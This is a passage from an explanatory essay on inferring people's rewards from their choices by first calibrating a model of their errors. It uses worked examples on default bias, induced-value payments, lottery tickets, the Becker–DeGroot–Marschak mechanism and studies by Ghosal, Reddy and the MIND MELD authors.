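Economists use similar restrictions to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe work by Gillingham and colleagues (2022) on Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world. Those taxes have varied little, so past data could not directly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car buyers wanted under the existing tax, then calculated how the same buyers would respond to other rates. If their model had let preferences change arbitrarily with the tax rate, it could have predicted any response. In calibration,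 the observer similarly holds the planner fixed.

### A worked example: keeping the default

Suppose the student books a study room every week. The booking system preselects one of two time slots, and the student can keep this default or switch. Suppose also that the student's planner belongs to the family

log-odds of keeping the default = β · d + b,

where d is the reward of the default slot minus the reward of the other slot, and b is a pull towards the default that has nothing to do with what the slots are worth. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of keeping the default divided by the probability of switching. Log-odds of 0 mean 50 per cent, 1 means about 73 per cent and 2.5 means about 92 per cent. With b = 0, this is the Boltzmann formula for two options.

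The supervisor calibrates with pairs of slots that differ only in how much the student is paid to use them. When both slots pay the same, the student keeps the default 62 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.5. Since d = 0, this gives b = 0.5. When the default pays £2 more, the student keeps it 92 per cent of the time, so

2.5 = β · 2 + 0.5,

which gives β = 1 for rewards measured in pounds.

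In the target task there are no payments. The default is a morning slot, the alternative is an afternoon slot, and the student keeps the morning slot 73 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1, so

d = (1 − 0.5) / 1 = 0.5.

The student prefers the morning slot by about 50p. An observer who used the same β but ignored the pull towards the default would have estimated £1.

Without calibration, the 73 per cent would fit any preference, because for any β and d the observer could set b = 1 − β · d. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a general version of this result for the comparisons people make to help train language models. Its formula has the same form, with β representing how much attention the person pays to the comparison. If the observer assumed that b is zero, the 73 per cent would show that the student prefers the morning, but it would not show by how much if β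 could differ between tasks.

### Why one calibration task is not enough

Suppose the supervisor had used only the task in which the default pays £2 more. Several planners in the family would fit the resulting log-odds of 2.5, and they would give very different answers in the target task:

| β | b | Inferred preference for the morning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | £0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | £0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −£1.00 |

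The last planner implies that the student would rather have the afternoon. Repeating the £2 task would measure the 92 per cent more precisely but would not help the supervisor choose between these planners, because they all predict it. Xing shows that when attention and the pull towards the default are both unknown, repeated answers to one comparison determine only the total β · d + b. The supervisor needs a second task with a different payment gap.

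The supervisor could test the formula itself with a third task. If the other slot pays £2 more than the default, the formula predicts log-odds of −1.5, so the student should keep the default 18 per cent of the time. If the student kept it half the time, the supervisor would know that the formula was wrong. The target task as described can't test the formula, because with one choice rate and one unknown preference, some value of d always fits perfectly.

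### When the planner is different in the target

The supervisor has assumed that b and β are the same with and without payments. But the student might be busier in the target task and so more inclined to leave the default alone, or might pay less attention when no money is at stake. The table below gives the preference for the morning slot that the same 73 per cent would imply in each case.

| Pull b in the target | If β = 1 | If β = 0.5 |
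|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £0.50 | £1.00 |
| 1 | £0 | £0 |
| 1.5 | −£0.50 | −£1.00 |

If β is wrong, the supervisor misjudges the strength of the preference but not its direction. An assistant with the wrong β would still book the right slot, but might wrongly pay 70p to secure it. An error in b can be worse because it can reverse the inferred preference. If the pull in the target is really 1.5, the student prefers the afternoon but still keeps the morning slot 73 per cent of the time. An assistant that relied on the calibrated value of 0.5 would book the morning slot permanently.

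Calibration can be useful even if the planner carries over only approximately. The student prefers the morning as long as b is below 1 in the target, so the pull could almost double without changing the direction of the supervisor's answer.

Experiments would have to show how far these numbers might move, but Xing gives some reason for caution. In the theory behind Xing's formula, the pull depends on what the person expects before looking closely at the options and on how much effort it takes to look, and both can differ between tasks. Xing also reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the right answers. The fitted value of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. If the student's log-odds were 0.5 above the default pull, a β of 0.45 would imply a difference of about 1.1 and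 a β of 2.70 would imply a difference of less than 0.2, so one person's β may be a poor guide to another's.

Participants' choices also shifted with their attention, much as they would if b were changing. Looking at one bar a second longer than the other went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it. A change of 0.5 would be enough to remove the student's apparent preference for mornings. Xing notes that people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it, so attention may not cause the whole effect.

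The supervisor can check b in the target task by sometimes preselecting the afternoon slot instead. The log-odds of keeping the afternoon are −β · d + b. Adding this to the log-odds of keeping the morning cancels the student's preference and leaves 2b. If the student keeps a preselected afternoon slot half the time, the sum is 1 + 0, so b is 0.5, as in the calibration tasks. If the student keeps it 88 per cent of the time, the sum is 1 + 2, so b is 1.5 and the student prefers the afternoon. The check assumes the pull is equally strong towards either slot. It does not test β, because the result gives only the product β · d.

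However much we check, we still need some restriction. If b can take any value for each slot in each world, the planner from the proof is allowed again, and every preference is possible.

### What identification requires

The observer can identify the target reward from calibration tasks under six conditions:

1. The student really pursues the reward that the observer has assumed in the calibration tasks. If the student dislikes the effort of switching slots, for example, some of the pull towards the default is a preference, and the supervisor should not treat all of it as error.

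2. The planner carries over to the target task. In the booking example, this means that b and β are the same with and without payments. Calibration data alone cannot confirm this, since they come only from tasks with known rewards.

3. The family of planners includes the student's planner. If the pull towards the default were stronger on Mondays, a formula with a single b would be wrong even if the student planned in exactly the same way in both kinds of task.

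4. The calibration tasks vary enough to fix every adjustable number in the family. The booking example has two such numbers and needs at least two different payment gaps. Ghosal and colleagues fit only β, using four known rewards and asking for feedback five times on each.

5. The observer measures rewards in the same unit in both kinds of task. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best, so the choice of unit often makes no difference within a single task. It matters when the observer carries β from one task to another. If the supervisor had paid in points worth 50p each but recorded them as pounds, the inferred preference of 50p would really be 25p.

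6. The observer can invert the planner, meaning that different target rewards lead to different behaviour. Consistent mistakes need not prevent this. In one of the simulations by Schwarzer and colleagues, a robot arm reached for the mirror image of its goal, and their method still inferred rewards that led to near-optimal behaviour. By contrast, a student who always kept the default would reveal nothing about either slot. Some ambiguity can remain even with a standard planner that the observer knows exactly. For a close relative of the Boltzmann planner in tasks with many steps, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour fixes the reward only up to a potential, a function that assigns an arbitrary number to each state.

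## How anyone can know what a person is pursuing

Every inference from a calibration task relies on the first of those six conditions, that the person is pursuing the reward the observer has assumed. Suppose an experimenter tells a man to collect as many coins as he can from a maze in ten minutes, and he comes out with three of the twenty. He may be bad at mazes, or he may not care about coins and have spent the time strolling. The experimenter doesn't know how skilled he is or how much he cares about coins, and she would need to know one to infer the other from his result.

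This is circular because she needs to know the reward to work out the planner, and she needs to know the planner to work out the reward from his performance.

A mistake here affects later inferences. Suppose each junction in the maze has one path with a coin and one without, and the man takes the coin path 73 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 1. If a coin is worth 1 to him, the Boltzmann formula gives β = 1. If a coin is worth only 0.2 to him, the same 73 per cent gives β = 5. Suppose his β is 5 and he moves on to a task he cares about, where one option is worth 1 more to him than the other. He chooses the better option more than 99 per cent of the time. An observer who had mistaken his boredom for clumsiness, and so used β = 1, would conclude that the difference was 5 instead of 1.

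To escape the circle, the experimenter has to learn what he wants from something other than his performance.

### Alice's poker hand

One obvious approach is to look for a situation where the person's goal is plain. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this with a poker example. Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards include another king and two tens, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which would give him four of a kind. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the pot, but she calls, which means she matches Bob's bet and they compare hands.

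Alice may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, having judged from his confident manner that she will probably lose. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and under either explanation Alice acts sensibly given what she believes about Bob's cards.

The natural test is to watch her play when she knows what Bob holds. If she calls even though she can see his four tens, she presumably isn't trying to win money. Armstrong and Mindermann accept in a footnote that we could tell her goal in practice by watching her in situations like this, but they add that anyone who judges people this way is already making many normative assumptions.

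Among other things, we assume that Alice knows four of a kind beats a full house. We also assume that she wants the same thing in both hands, although she might want money early in the evening and Bob later on. Finally, we assume that when she can see which action leads to which result, she takes the action that leads to the result she wants. Without this last assumption, Alice could want money and still call against four tens, because she reliably does the opposite of what would get it.

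Showing her the cards does help, because a false belief about Bob's hand can no longer explain the call. Most people would readily accept the remaining assumptions. A calibration task is meant to create this kind of situation.

### Inducing a value

For decades, experimental economists have had their subjects trade items with no value of their own and promised to buy the items back for cash. They did this because they wanted to test theories of markets and could not see how much their subjects valued ordinary goods. In *Experimental economics*, Smith (1976) explained the reasoning behind the practice. He called this reasoning induced value theory and had developed it in seminars at Purdue University in the 1960s.

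Suppose an experimenter will redeem a buyer's first token for £5, the second for £3 and the third for £1. The market price is £2. The first token earns the buyer £3 and the second earns £1, but the third loses £1, so the buyer should stop at two. In general, if q tokens redeem for R(q) and each costs p, the buyer ends up with

M = R(q) − p · q

and enjoys it to the extent U(M). The experimenter doesn't know U and does not need to. As long as U rises with M, the quantity that makes M largest also makes U(M) largest. A miser and a person with only a mild interest in money should both buy two tokens.

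The argument needs several conditions, which Smith set out more fully in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). People must want more of the payment rather than less. The payment must depend on what they do, and they must understand how. A fee for turning up does not count, since they keep it whatever they choose. The payment must outweigh whatever else they care about in the task, such as boredom or the effort of thinking. And people should know only their own payments, so that envy or generosity toward the others can't affect their choices.

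The buyer's other motives can be strong enough to outweigh the payment. If the buyer dislikes haggling so much that each purchase is as unpleasant as losing £1.50, the buyer will take the first token, which earns £3, and refuse the second, which earns only £1. An experimenter who assumed that the buyer cared only about payment would wrongly record the refusal as a mistake.

Economists can partly check whether payments motivate participants as intended. If prices and quantities in a laboratory market match the theory's predictions, that supports both the theory and the assumption that the payments worked. But a failed prediction is harder to interpret. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, explains that every experiment also rests on auxiliary hypotheses, for instance that the payoffs were adequate and the instructions clear, and any of these may be the reason a prediction failed.

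People's goals are harder to identify in calibration tasks, because researchers use these tasks to study mistakes. They look at choices where people did not get the most money they could, but the money seems not to have affected those choices, which is also a reason to doubt that people were pursuing it. Evidence that they wanted the money has to come from other choices. If the buyer always takes tokens that earn £1 when the decision is simple, a refusal of £1 in a complicated decision looks more like confusion than indifference.

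### Payment in lottery tickets

The token argument works because the buyer knows how much money each choice will bring. When the outcome is uncertain, knowing that people like more money is no longer enough to tell which choice is best for them. Someone might be offered either £4 for certain or an even chance of £10, which is worth £5 on average. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, the £4 gives them 2 units of satisfaction and the gamble gives an average of 1.58, half the square root of 10. Taking the £4 is then the right choice, but an observer who treated pounds as the reward would call it an error.

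In his interview with Shah, Filan mentioned a device from microeconomics for getting around this, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. He said that the assumption of a known reward seems realistic at first and unrealistic on reflection, and he offered the device as a reason to think it a little less unrealistic than that. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used the device in bargaining experiments in 1979. There is a single prize, say £50, and each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of winning it. Someone with n tickets then has an expected utility of

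u(£0) + (n / 100) · (u(£50) − u(£0)).

This expression is linear in n no matter how satisfaction grows with money, so two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one. An even chance of 10 tickets gives a 5 per cent chance of the prize and 4 certain tickets give a 4 per cent chance, so anyone who prefers £50 to nothing should take the gamble. Filan pointed out that the experimenter can hand out only a limited number of tickets before the person is certain to win.

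A more serious worry for calibration is that paying people in tickets works only if they combine probabilities correctly, seeing an even chance of a 10 per cent chance as a 5 per cent chance. Someone who instead treats tickets like money, valuing each one a little less than the last, will choose the 4 certain tickets for the same reason as before. A calibration task might be meant to measure errors in handling probabilities, but this method of payment assumes that people don't make them.

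The tests have had mixed results. In *Money does not induce risk neutral behavior, but binary lotteries do even worse* (1999), Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink had people choose between lotteries and put values on them, paying one group in tickets and another in money. The group paid in tickets departed further from choosing the highest average payoff, and the gap grew when people had easy access to the averages. Glenn Harrison, Jimmy Martínez-Correa and Todd Swarthout got a more favourable result in *Inducing risk neutral preferences with binary lotteries* (2013). They gave each person a single choice, so that nobody had to think about how several choices would combine. Their subjects were generally cautious when the stakes were money, and tickets moved them significantly towards the highest average. The effect also appeared when people made several choices and were paid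 for one of them.

A shift in the right direction helps an economist who wants caution to interfere less with a market experiment. But an observer can justifiably treat tickets as the true reward, and every departure from the best average as an error, only if people reach that average when they make no errors. Neither experiment establishes that any particular person would do so.

Experimenters can often do without tickets by offering choices with guaranteed payments, as Smith did. The order of the payments is then enough to identify a mistake, but not to fit β, because the Boltzmann formula uses the size of the difference between two options, and £20 may not be ten times as good as £2.

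### A mistake that looks like a preference

A person can want the money and have enough of it at stake but still be wrong about the rules. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) showed how misleading this can be by asking people to price an object whose value everyone knew.

Each student in a classroom received a card that the experimenter would redeem for $2. The student could also try to sell the card through the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which economists often use to find out what things are worth to people. The student wrote down an asking price, and the experimenter then drew a price at random between $0 and $8. If the drawn price was above the asking price, the student sold the card at the drawn price. Otherwise the student kept the card.

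Under these rules the best asking price is $2. The asking price decides whether the sale happens, but not how much the student gets for the card. A student who asks $3 and sees a draw of $2.50 keeps a card worth $2 instead of selling it for $2.50. Yet only 41 of 245 students asked for the best price, and most of the others asked for too much. After feedback and a second try, 69 per cent were still more than five cents away from $2.

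Cason and Plott's explanation is that many students thought they would receive the price they had asked for, as they would in an ordinary sale. We can work out what such a student should do. If every price up to a maximum H is equally likely, and the card is worth v, an asking price of b leads to a sale with probability (H − b)/H. The student expects

[(H − b) · b + b · v] / H,

which is largest at b = (H + v)/2. With a $2 card and a top price of $8, that is $5. The formula also predicts that asking prices will rise with the top price, which is irrelevant under the real rules. Cason and Plott did find that the top price influenced what students asked.

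An observer who trusted the procedure but did not know what the card was worth would have concluded that a student asking $5 valued it at $5. Psychologists and economists have used procedures like this to argue that people value things more once they own them, which they call the endowment effect. Cason and Plott argued that some of the evidence for such unusual preferences might come from people who had misunderstood the task. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the original result in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*.

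The students' misunderstanding is a false belief, so it belongs in the planner. The card is therefore quite a good calibration task, because an observer who has seen it could correct for the error. If a student with the same misunderstanding asks $6 for another object under the same rules, then $6 = (8 + v)/2 and the object is worth $4 to the student. But the correction would be wrong at a car boot sale, where sellers get the price they ask for. It also would not apply to a student who had misunderstood the aim instead of the rules, perhaps thinking that the experimenter wanted to see who dared to ask the most, because that student would be pursuing a different reward.

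The payment gave students little reason to avoid the error. If all prices are equally likely, asking $3 instead of $2 costs a student about 6 cents on average, and asking $5 costs about 56 cents. Larger payments might make people think harder, but they would not help someone who is sure of the wrong rule.

### Checking that people understand

Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, tested whether the endowment effect would still appear among people who clearly understood the task. They randomly assigned sessions of students in Zurich to be buyers or sellers of a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs. Each student went down a list of 21 prices from 0 to 20 francs and chose whether to trade at each one, rather than naming a price. The students also had to work out what their choices would earn them at every price, and they received a bonus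 of 2 francs if they got all 21 answers right on the first attempt.

This time 98 of 139 students made the best choices, and the average valuations were close to the true value, at 8.43 francs for buyers and 9.01 for sellers. When the students then repeated the procedure with a box of chocolates, buyers valued it at 4.78 francs on average and sellers at 8.62.

Bartling and colleagues then looked only at the 81 students who had made the best choices for the card and got every calculation right on the first try in both rounds.

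| | Buyers' average (francs) | Sellers' average (francs) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every check (81 students) | 4.63 | 7.65 | 3.02 |
| Failed at least one (58 students) | 5.00 | 9.91 | 4.91 |

A clear gap remains among the students who understood the rules, so confusion can't be the whole explanation. It might still be part of it, because the gap is more than a third smaller in the group that passed, though with groups this size the difference could be chance.

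The checks are also a little easier than they sound. For the card, the screen showed the final payment from each choice side by side, so a student could pick the larger number in every row without understanding why the procedure worked. Students couldn't do this for the chocolates, because one side of the row read something like "18 francs and a box of chocolates".

Even if the 81 students understood perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether the gap reflects a preference or an error. It is a preference if the sellers have come to like the chocolates more, or expect to be sorry to lose them. But they may be haggling out of habit, which would make it an error. Bartling and colleagues say they did not try to settle this. The answer would matter to an assistant deciding whether to accept an offer of 6 francs on a seller's behalf. The assistant should refuse if the box is worth 7.65 francs to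 the seller, but accept if owning the box has distorted the seller's judgement and its worth is closer to 4.63.

### Bets

So far the observer has tried to set the whole reward. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that the observer can learn about mistakes from a weaker assumption, that people want money equally whichever way some event turns out.

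Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times in a row, and someone would rather win £10 if the next toss is tails than £12 if it is heads. If they value a pound equally after either result, this preference makes sense only if they think tails is more likely, since the prize for tails is smaller. The coin is fair, so that belief is false, and we have found a mistake without knowing how much they like money. If we don't assume that they value a pound equally after either result, they might just enjoy winning on tails, and the choice would not be a mistake.

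The assumption is hard to doubt for a coin, but it is less safe for events people care about. The student with the late paper might be offered a choice between £10 if the paper is late and £10 if it is on time. The student thinks the chance of being late is 40 per cent, but being late would also mean losing a bursary and needing the money twice as much. The bet on lateness is therefore worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the bet on punctuality is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The student bets on lateness as a kind of insurance, and an observer who relied on Kőszegi and Rabin's assumption would wrongly conclude that the student expects to be late.

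The observer could ask for bets on something that makes no difference to the student, such as how long other students took to finish similar papers. But bets about other people would miss the planning fallacy, the mistake the observer is looking for, because it concerns people's own projects.

### What each safeguard supports

The experimenter in the coin maze can tell the man what she wants, but he may not want it too. Ghosal and colleagues rely on people's willingness to cooperate when they give them a reward function and ask for feedback according to it. If the man can correctly say what each coin pays and when the time runs out, he probably isn't failing because he misread the rules. Paying him for each coin gives him his own reason to collect them, as long as the payment matters more to him than avoiding boredom or embarrassment, or pleasing the experimenter.

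None of this shows that he was trying when he took the wrong turning, so the experimenter has to assume that a person who understands that one path pays more, and has no apparent reason to avoid it, wants to take it. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can do without. It is among the mildest, but an experimenter can make it only about things she can offer as a prize, and people care about many things that nobody can set by instruction.

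Small motives that an observer overlooks can still mislead her. The supervisor who offered prizes for short writing jobs attributed the missed dates to the student's poor sense of time. But perhaps the student wanted both to win the prizes and to hand in good work, and each time knowingly gave up the prize to write a better piece. The student's sense of time would then be accurate, and the late paper would be evidence that the student cares more about quality than about deadlines.

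The supervisor could investigate why the student's work is late by asking the student to predict, before each job, when it will be finished. A student who misjudges how long the work takes will predict a date before the deadline and miss it. A student who accepts being late in order to do better work will predict a date after the deadline and be right, provided the student wants to answer honestly.

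## Fitting a few numbers that describe a person's errors

Suppose the man in the coin maze is trying to collect coins, and each one is worth 1 to him. The experimenter can then treat every coin he misses as a mistake and try to describe the pattern. The simplest way is to pick a formula for human error with a few adjustable numbers, then find the values that best match what he did. Ghosal and colleagues studied the case where the rationality coefficient β is the only adjustable number.

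### Finding the most likely β

Their method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the β that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. If the person chose c₁, c₂ and so on, and r is the known reward, the estimate is

β̂ = the β that maximises Σᵢ ( β · r(cᵢ) − log Σ_c exp(β · r(c)) ).

The hat marks an estimate. The expression in the outer brackets is the logarithm of the Boltzmann probability of the person's i-th choice, and its inner sum runs over all the options the person had at that point.

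If the man takes the coin path at 16 of 20 junctions, β̂ is the logarithm of 16/4, or about 1.4. With only 20 choices, this estimate is rough, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.5. If he takes the coin path at all 20 junctions, the estimate is infinite, because a larger β always fits a perfect score better. Someone who takes the coin path 95 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 2.9, has a 36 per cent chance of such a score. An observer can prevent infinite estimates by assuming, before seeing any choices, that very large values of β are unlikely.

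For one-off choices like these, the estimate depends only on the person's total score. β̂ is the value at which a simulated Boltzmann chooser facing the same junctions would collect, on average, as many coins as the man did. If one man misses four coins at random and another misses the four around a sharp left turn, they get the same β̂, although the second man's errors are much easier to predict.

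Many researchers skip the fitting and set β to 1. This default means little by itself, because β depends on the units of the reward, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) and, for competitive games, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) point out.

### Three kinds of feedback

The main simulations by Ghosal and colleagues take place on a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours. A reward function gives the number of points for landing on each colour. A simulated person who knows the reward can communicate it to a robot in three ways:

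- In a demonstration, the person steers across the grid. Each step is a Boltzmann choice among the possible moves, valued by the points they bring now and the points they can be expected to bring later.
- In a comparison, the person sees two routes and picks the better one.
- In an emergency stop, the person sees the route a robot plans to take and picks the point where it should halt. If the tiles along the route are worth 1, 1, −3 and 1, the running totals are 1, 2, −1 and 0, so the robot should stop on the second tile. With β = 1, the person picks that tile 64 per cent of the time.

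Demonstrating a route can be much harder than comparing two, so one person may need a different β for each kind of feedback. The robot first estimates β from the person's feedback on four known rewards. It then asks for feedback five times on a new reward and uses the estimate, β̂, to infer what that reward is. Ghosal and colleagues compared this method with a default of β = 1 and with an "oracle" that had the true β. When the simulated people made a lot of mistakes, using β̂ worked much better than the default and about as well as the oracle.

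A robot can also use β̂ to decide what kind of feedback to ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations gave the most information about reliable people and comparisons gave more about unreliable people, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A demonstration can be informative because the person could have chosen any route, but an unreliable person will often take one that fits almost any reward. A comparison leaves only two routes, and the robot can pick them so that either answer is useful.

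### Guessing too high and guessing too low

Overestimating β did more harm in these simulations than underestimating it. An example shows why. Suppose a robot asks someone to compare five pairs of routes to learn whether they care about tile colours. If they do, the better route is worth 1 more in each of the first four pairs and 2 more in the fifth. If they don't, the two routes in each pair are worth the same.

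In fact the person does care. If the robot starts out thinking both possibilities equally likely, it ends up with these odds:

| Person's answers | Robot assumes β = 0.5 | Robot assumes β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First four right, fifth wrong | 1.3 to 1 that the person cares | 700 to 1 that the person doesn't care |
| All five right | 3.5 to 1 that the person cares | 31 to 1 that the person cares |

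A robot that assumes β = 5 treats choosing an option worth 2 less than the best one as almost impossible, so a single such mistake outweighs four correct answers. A person whose β is really 0.5 would get the fifth comparison wrong 27 per cent of the time. The opposite error is less serious, because a robot that assumes 0.5 about a very reliable person still reaches the right answer but is less sure of it.

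Ghosal and colleagues support this with three propositions. One concerns a person who picks an option worth Δ less than the best available. In that case

P(choice | true reward, β̂) ≤ exp(−β̂ · Δ),

so a higher β̂ makes the true reward look exponentially less likely after a mistake. Another is that the robot grows more confident as β̂ rises, until in the limit it keeps only the rewards under which the person's choice was the best one.

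The remaining proposition is that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the most likely rewards whatever β̂ is. This is too strong, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward. Suppose the person picks a route that is truly worth 1 more than the alternative. A reward that made it worth 2 more would give that choice a higher probability at any β̂ above zero. A weaker claim is true, and it is enough for the asymmetry. When the person picks the best of n options, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n, the probability of picking it at random.

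Without a good estimate of β, it is safer to err on the low side if the aim is to limit regret. When the assumed β was too low, the robot still found good routes, but its estimates of the points for each colour were less accurate. An assistant that has to weigh a preference against a price, as with the study-room slots, would need those estimates to be right.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe. Myopic people give too little weight to later points. People with an extremal bias pay too much attention to the most intense moment of a route. Optimists overestimate the chance that a move will turn out well, and pessimists underestimate it.

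Fitting β gave lower regret than the default of 1 for both myopia and extremal bias. This was true even though the default was in one sense correct, since each of these people was Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 about their distorted values. The robot could not represent the bias, but a lower β let it treat some of the biased choices as noise. Regret was scaled so that 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is no better than moving at random. In a test with both biases at once, the average regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for an oracle given the exact biases.

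Fitting β made no difference for optimism. To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β separately for each reward function, using the simulated person's exact policy so that chance did not affect the results. For myopic people the values were nearly the same, so a β̂ fitted on one reward function would also suit another. For optimists the values varied much more. This makes sense if an optimist's mistakes lose a lot of reward mainly when bad tiles lie close to good ones, which depends on the reward function.

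A stable β̂ doesn't guarantee success either. The most troubling case was severe myopia, where points one step later counted for only a tenth as much. The fitted β was almost the same for every reward and the Boltzmann formula matched the behaviour closely, but the robot did worse than the oracle because almost every candidate reward matched the behaviour equally well. With extreme optimism or pessimism, every candidate matched it equally badly. An observer could therefore get a good fit and a stable β̂ in the calibration tasks and still be unable to tell the target rewards apart. To notice the problem, the observer has to check how well several rewards explain the behaviour in the target task.

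The benefit of fitting also depended on the kind of feedback. Fitting helped with comparisons by myopic people, though over a narrower range of myopia than with demonstrations. It hardly helped with emergency stops.

### Seven people on a grid

Researchers choose β for simulated people. *MAVRL* (2026), which also combines several kinds of feedback, sets β to 5 for comparisons in its simulations. To test whether fitting β helps with real mistakes, Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven people aged 21 to 58.

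Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately awkward. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the person pressed nothing. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour.

For each of the five rewards, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four, then inferred the remaining reward as if they didn't know it. This gave 35 trials. Fitting β worked better than setting β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

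Seven people are too few to show how common such a benefit is. The paper's error bars treat the 35 trials as independent, although each person's five trials reflect the same habits and share much of the same calibration data. If the significance tests do the same, they overstate the evidence. A simple test that counted each person once would give p = 0.016 if fitting had helped all seven people and p = 0.125 if it had helped six.

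The study also doesn't show that each person needed their own calibration, since one β estimated from a few other people might have worked just as well. The calibration and target trials used the same controls and the same kind of map, so β was unlikely to change much between them.

### Misjudging how a machine moves

A single β poorly describes someone who is careful about some things and careless about others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore gives each feature of the reward its own rationality value. If someone showing a robot how to carry coffee seems to have forgotten about a laptop, they might get a high value for keeping the cup upright and a low one for keeping it away from the laptop.

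People can also make mistakes because they are wrong about what their actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that a person plans nearly optimally for the world as they imagine it. The numbers to fit describe this imagined world, for example how strong the person thinks an engine is. The algorithm starts with a known goal and a guess about the physics the person imagines. It calculates how valuable each action would be if the guess were true, and uses the Boltzmann formula to turn these values into probabilities. It then adjusts the guess until the probabilities match what the person did.

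With only one calibration task, the estimate of a person's beliefs can be absurd. Suppose the goal is always to reach a flag on the left. Anything the person does will make sense if they believe that every action leads straight to that flag. This belief no longer explains their actions in a second task where the flag is on the right. In simulations, more tasks led to more accurate estimates of the person's beliefs.

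Reddy and colleagues then used the estimated beliefs to infer rewards on a simulated grid. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered accurate rewards with these beliefs, but failed under the assumption that the simulated person understood the world correctly. Estimating the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from known rewards. This is fairly direct evidence for calibration, at least when the simulated person fits the assumed model.

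Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. Each of the nine possible landing sites counted as a separate task. The players crashed often, and the physics that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real one. To help them, the software worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

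The players' goal was clear. Even without help, they agreed that they understood how to complete the task, with an average rating of 6.42 out of 7. It is less certain whether they held false beliefs about the physics. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly would also play as if the game were slower. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might benefit anyone who was struggling. Reddy and colleagues also mention the possibility that people know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

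These explanations may be equally good for helping someone land, but they predict different behavior in other tasks. A player with slow reactions would stop making the mistake if given unlimited time to plan a landing, while a player with false beliefs would not. The experiment with people also inferred only where each player wanted the craft to go next, not a whole reward function.

### Correcting a teacher's steering

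In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) calibrated people who were teaching a simulated car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. The teacher watches the car drive and turns a steering wheel to show what it should do. Some teachers turn the wheel too far or not far enough, and some turn it too early or too late.

First, 76 people gave corrections for the same 16 recorded drives, the first four only for practice. Software planned the best path from each point and calculated the correct wheel position. A neural network then learned to predict the gap between each person's steering and the correct steering, with a list of numbers representing that person's style. For a new teacher, the researchers kept the network fixed and adjusted only this list. Most of the data needed to describe human error therefore came from other people, and the new teacher only had to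 complete the calibration drives.

Another 42 people completed these drives and then taught the car a new course in three ways, in random order. With MIND MELD, the car learned from their steering after the method had corrected it for their errors. With DAgger, an established method, the car learned from their steering without this correction. With behavioural cloning, it copied their own driving. The car reached the ball 2.1 times as often with MIND MELD as with DAgger, and 2.6 times as often as with behavioural cloning. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger tended to be larger for people who steered late (correlation 0.36).

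This experiment gives stronger evidence than the grid study because it had many more participants and measured whether the car learned the task. But it didn't test applying the same average correction to everyone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning each person's style.

The correction was less accurate for people who had not helped to train the network. On the calibration drives, it improved steering by 55 per cent for the original group and 37.6 per cent for the new teachers. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) had reported a 63 per cent improvement in a pilot, on a drive held back from training, but all 34 participants had helped to train the network.

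MIND MELD needs the correct action at every moment of the calibration drives, not just the goal, and it doesn't infer a reward. The pilot paper acknowledges that this assumes a single best solution, and that one driver might prefer a scenic route and another the fastest. If a teacher steered towards the scenic route, the software would record this as an error and the network would learn to remove it.

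The method also assumes that a teacher's style stays the same. A follow-up, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), aims to have the robot show people how to give better demonstrations. If this works, the original calibration will no longer describe the teacher.

### Estimating the reliability of raters

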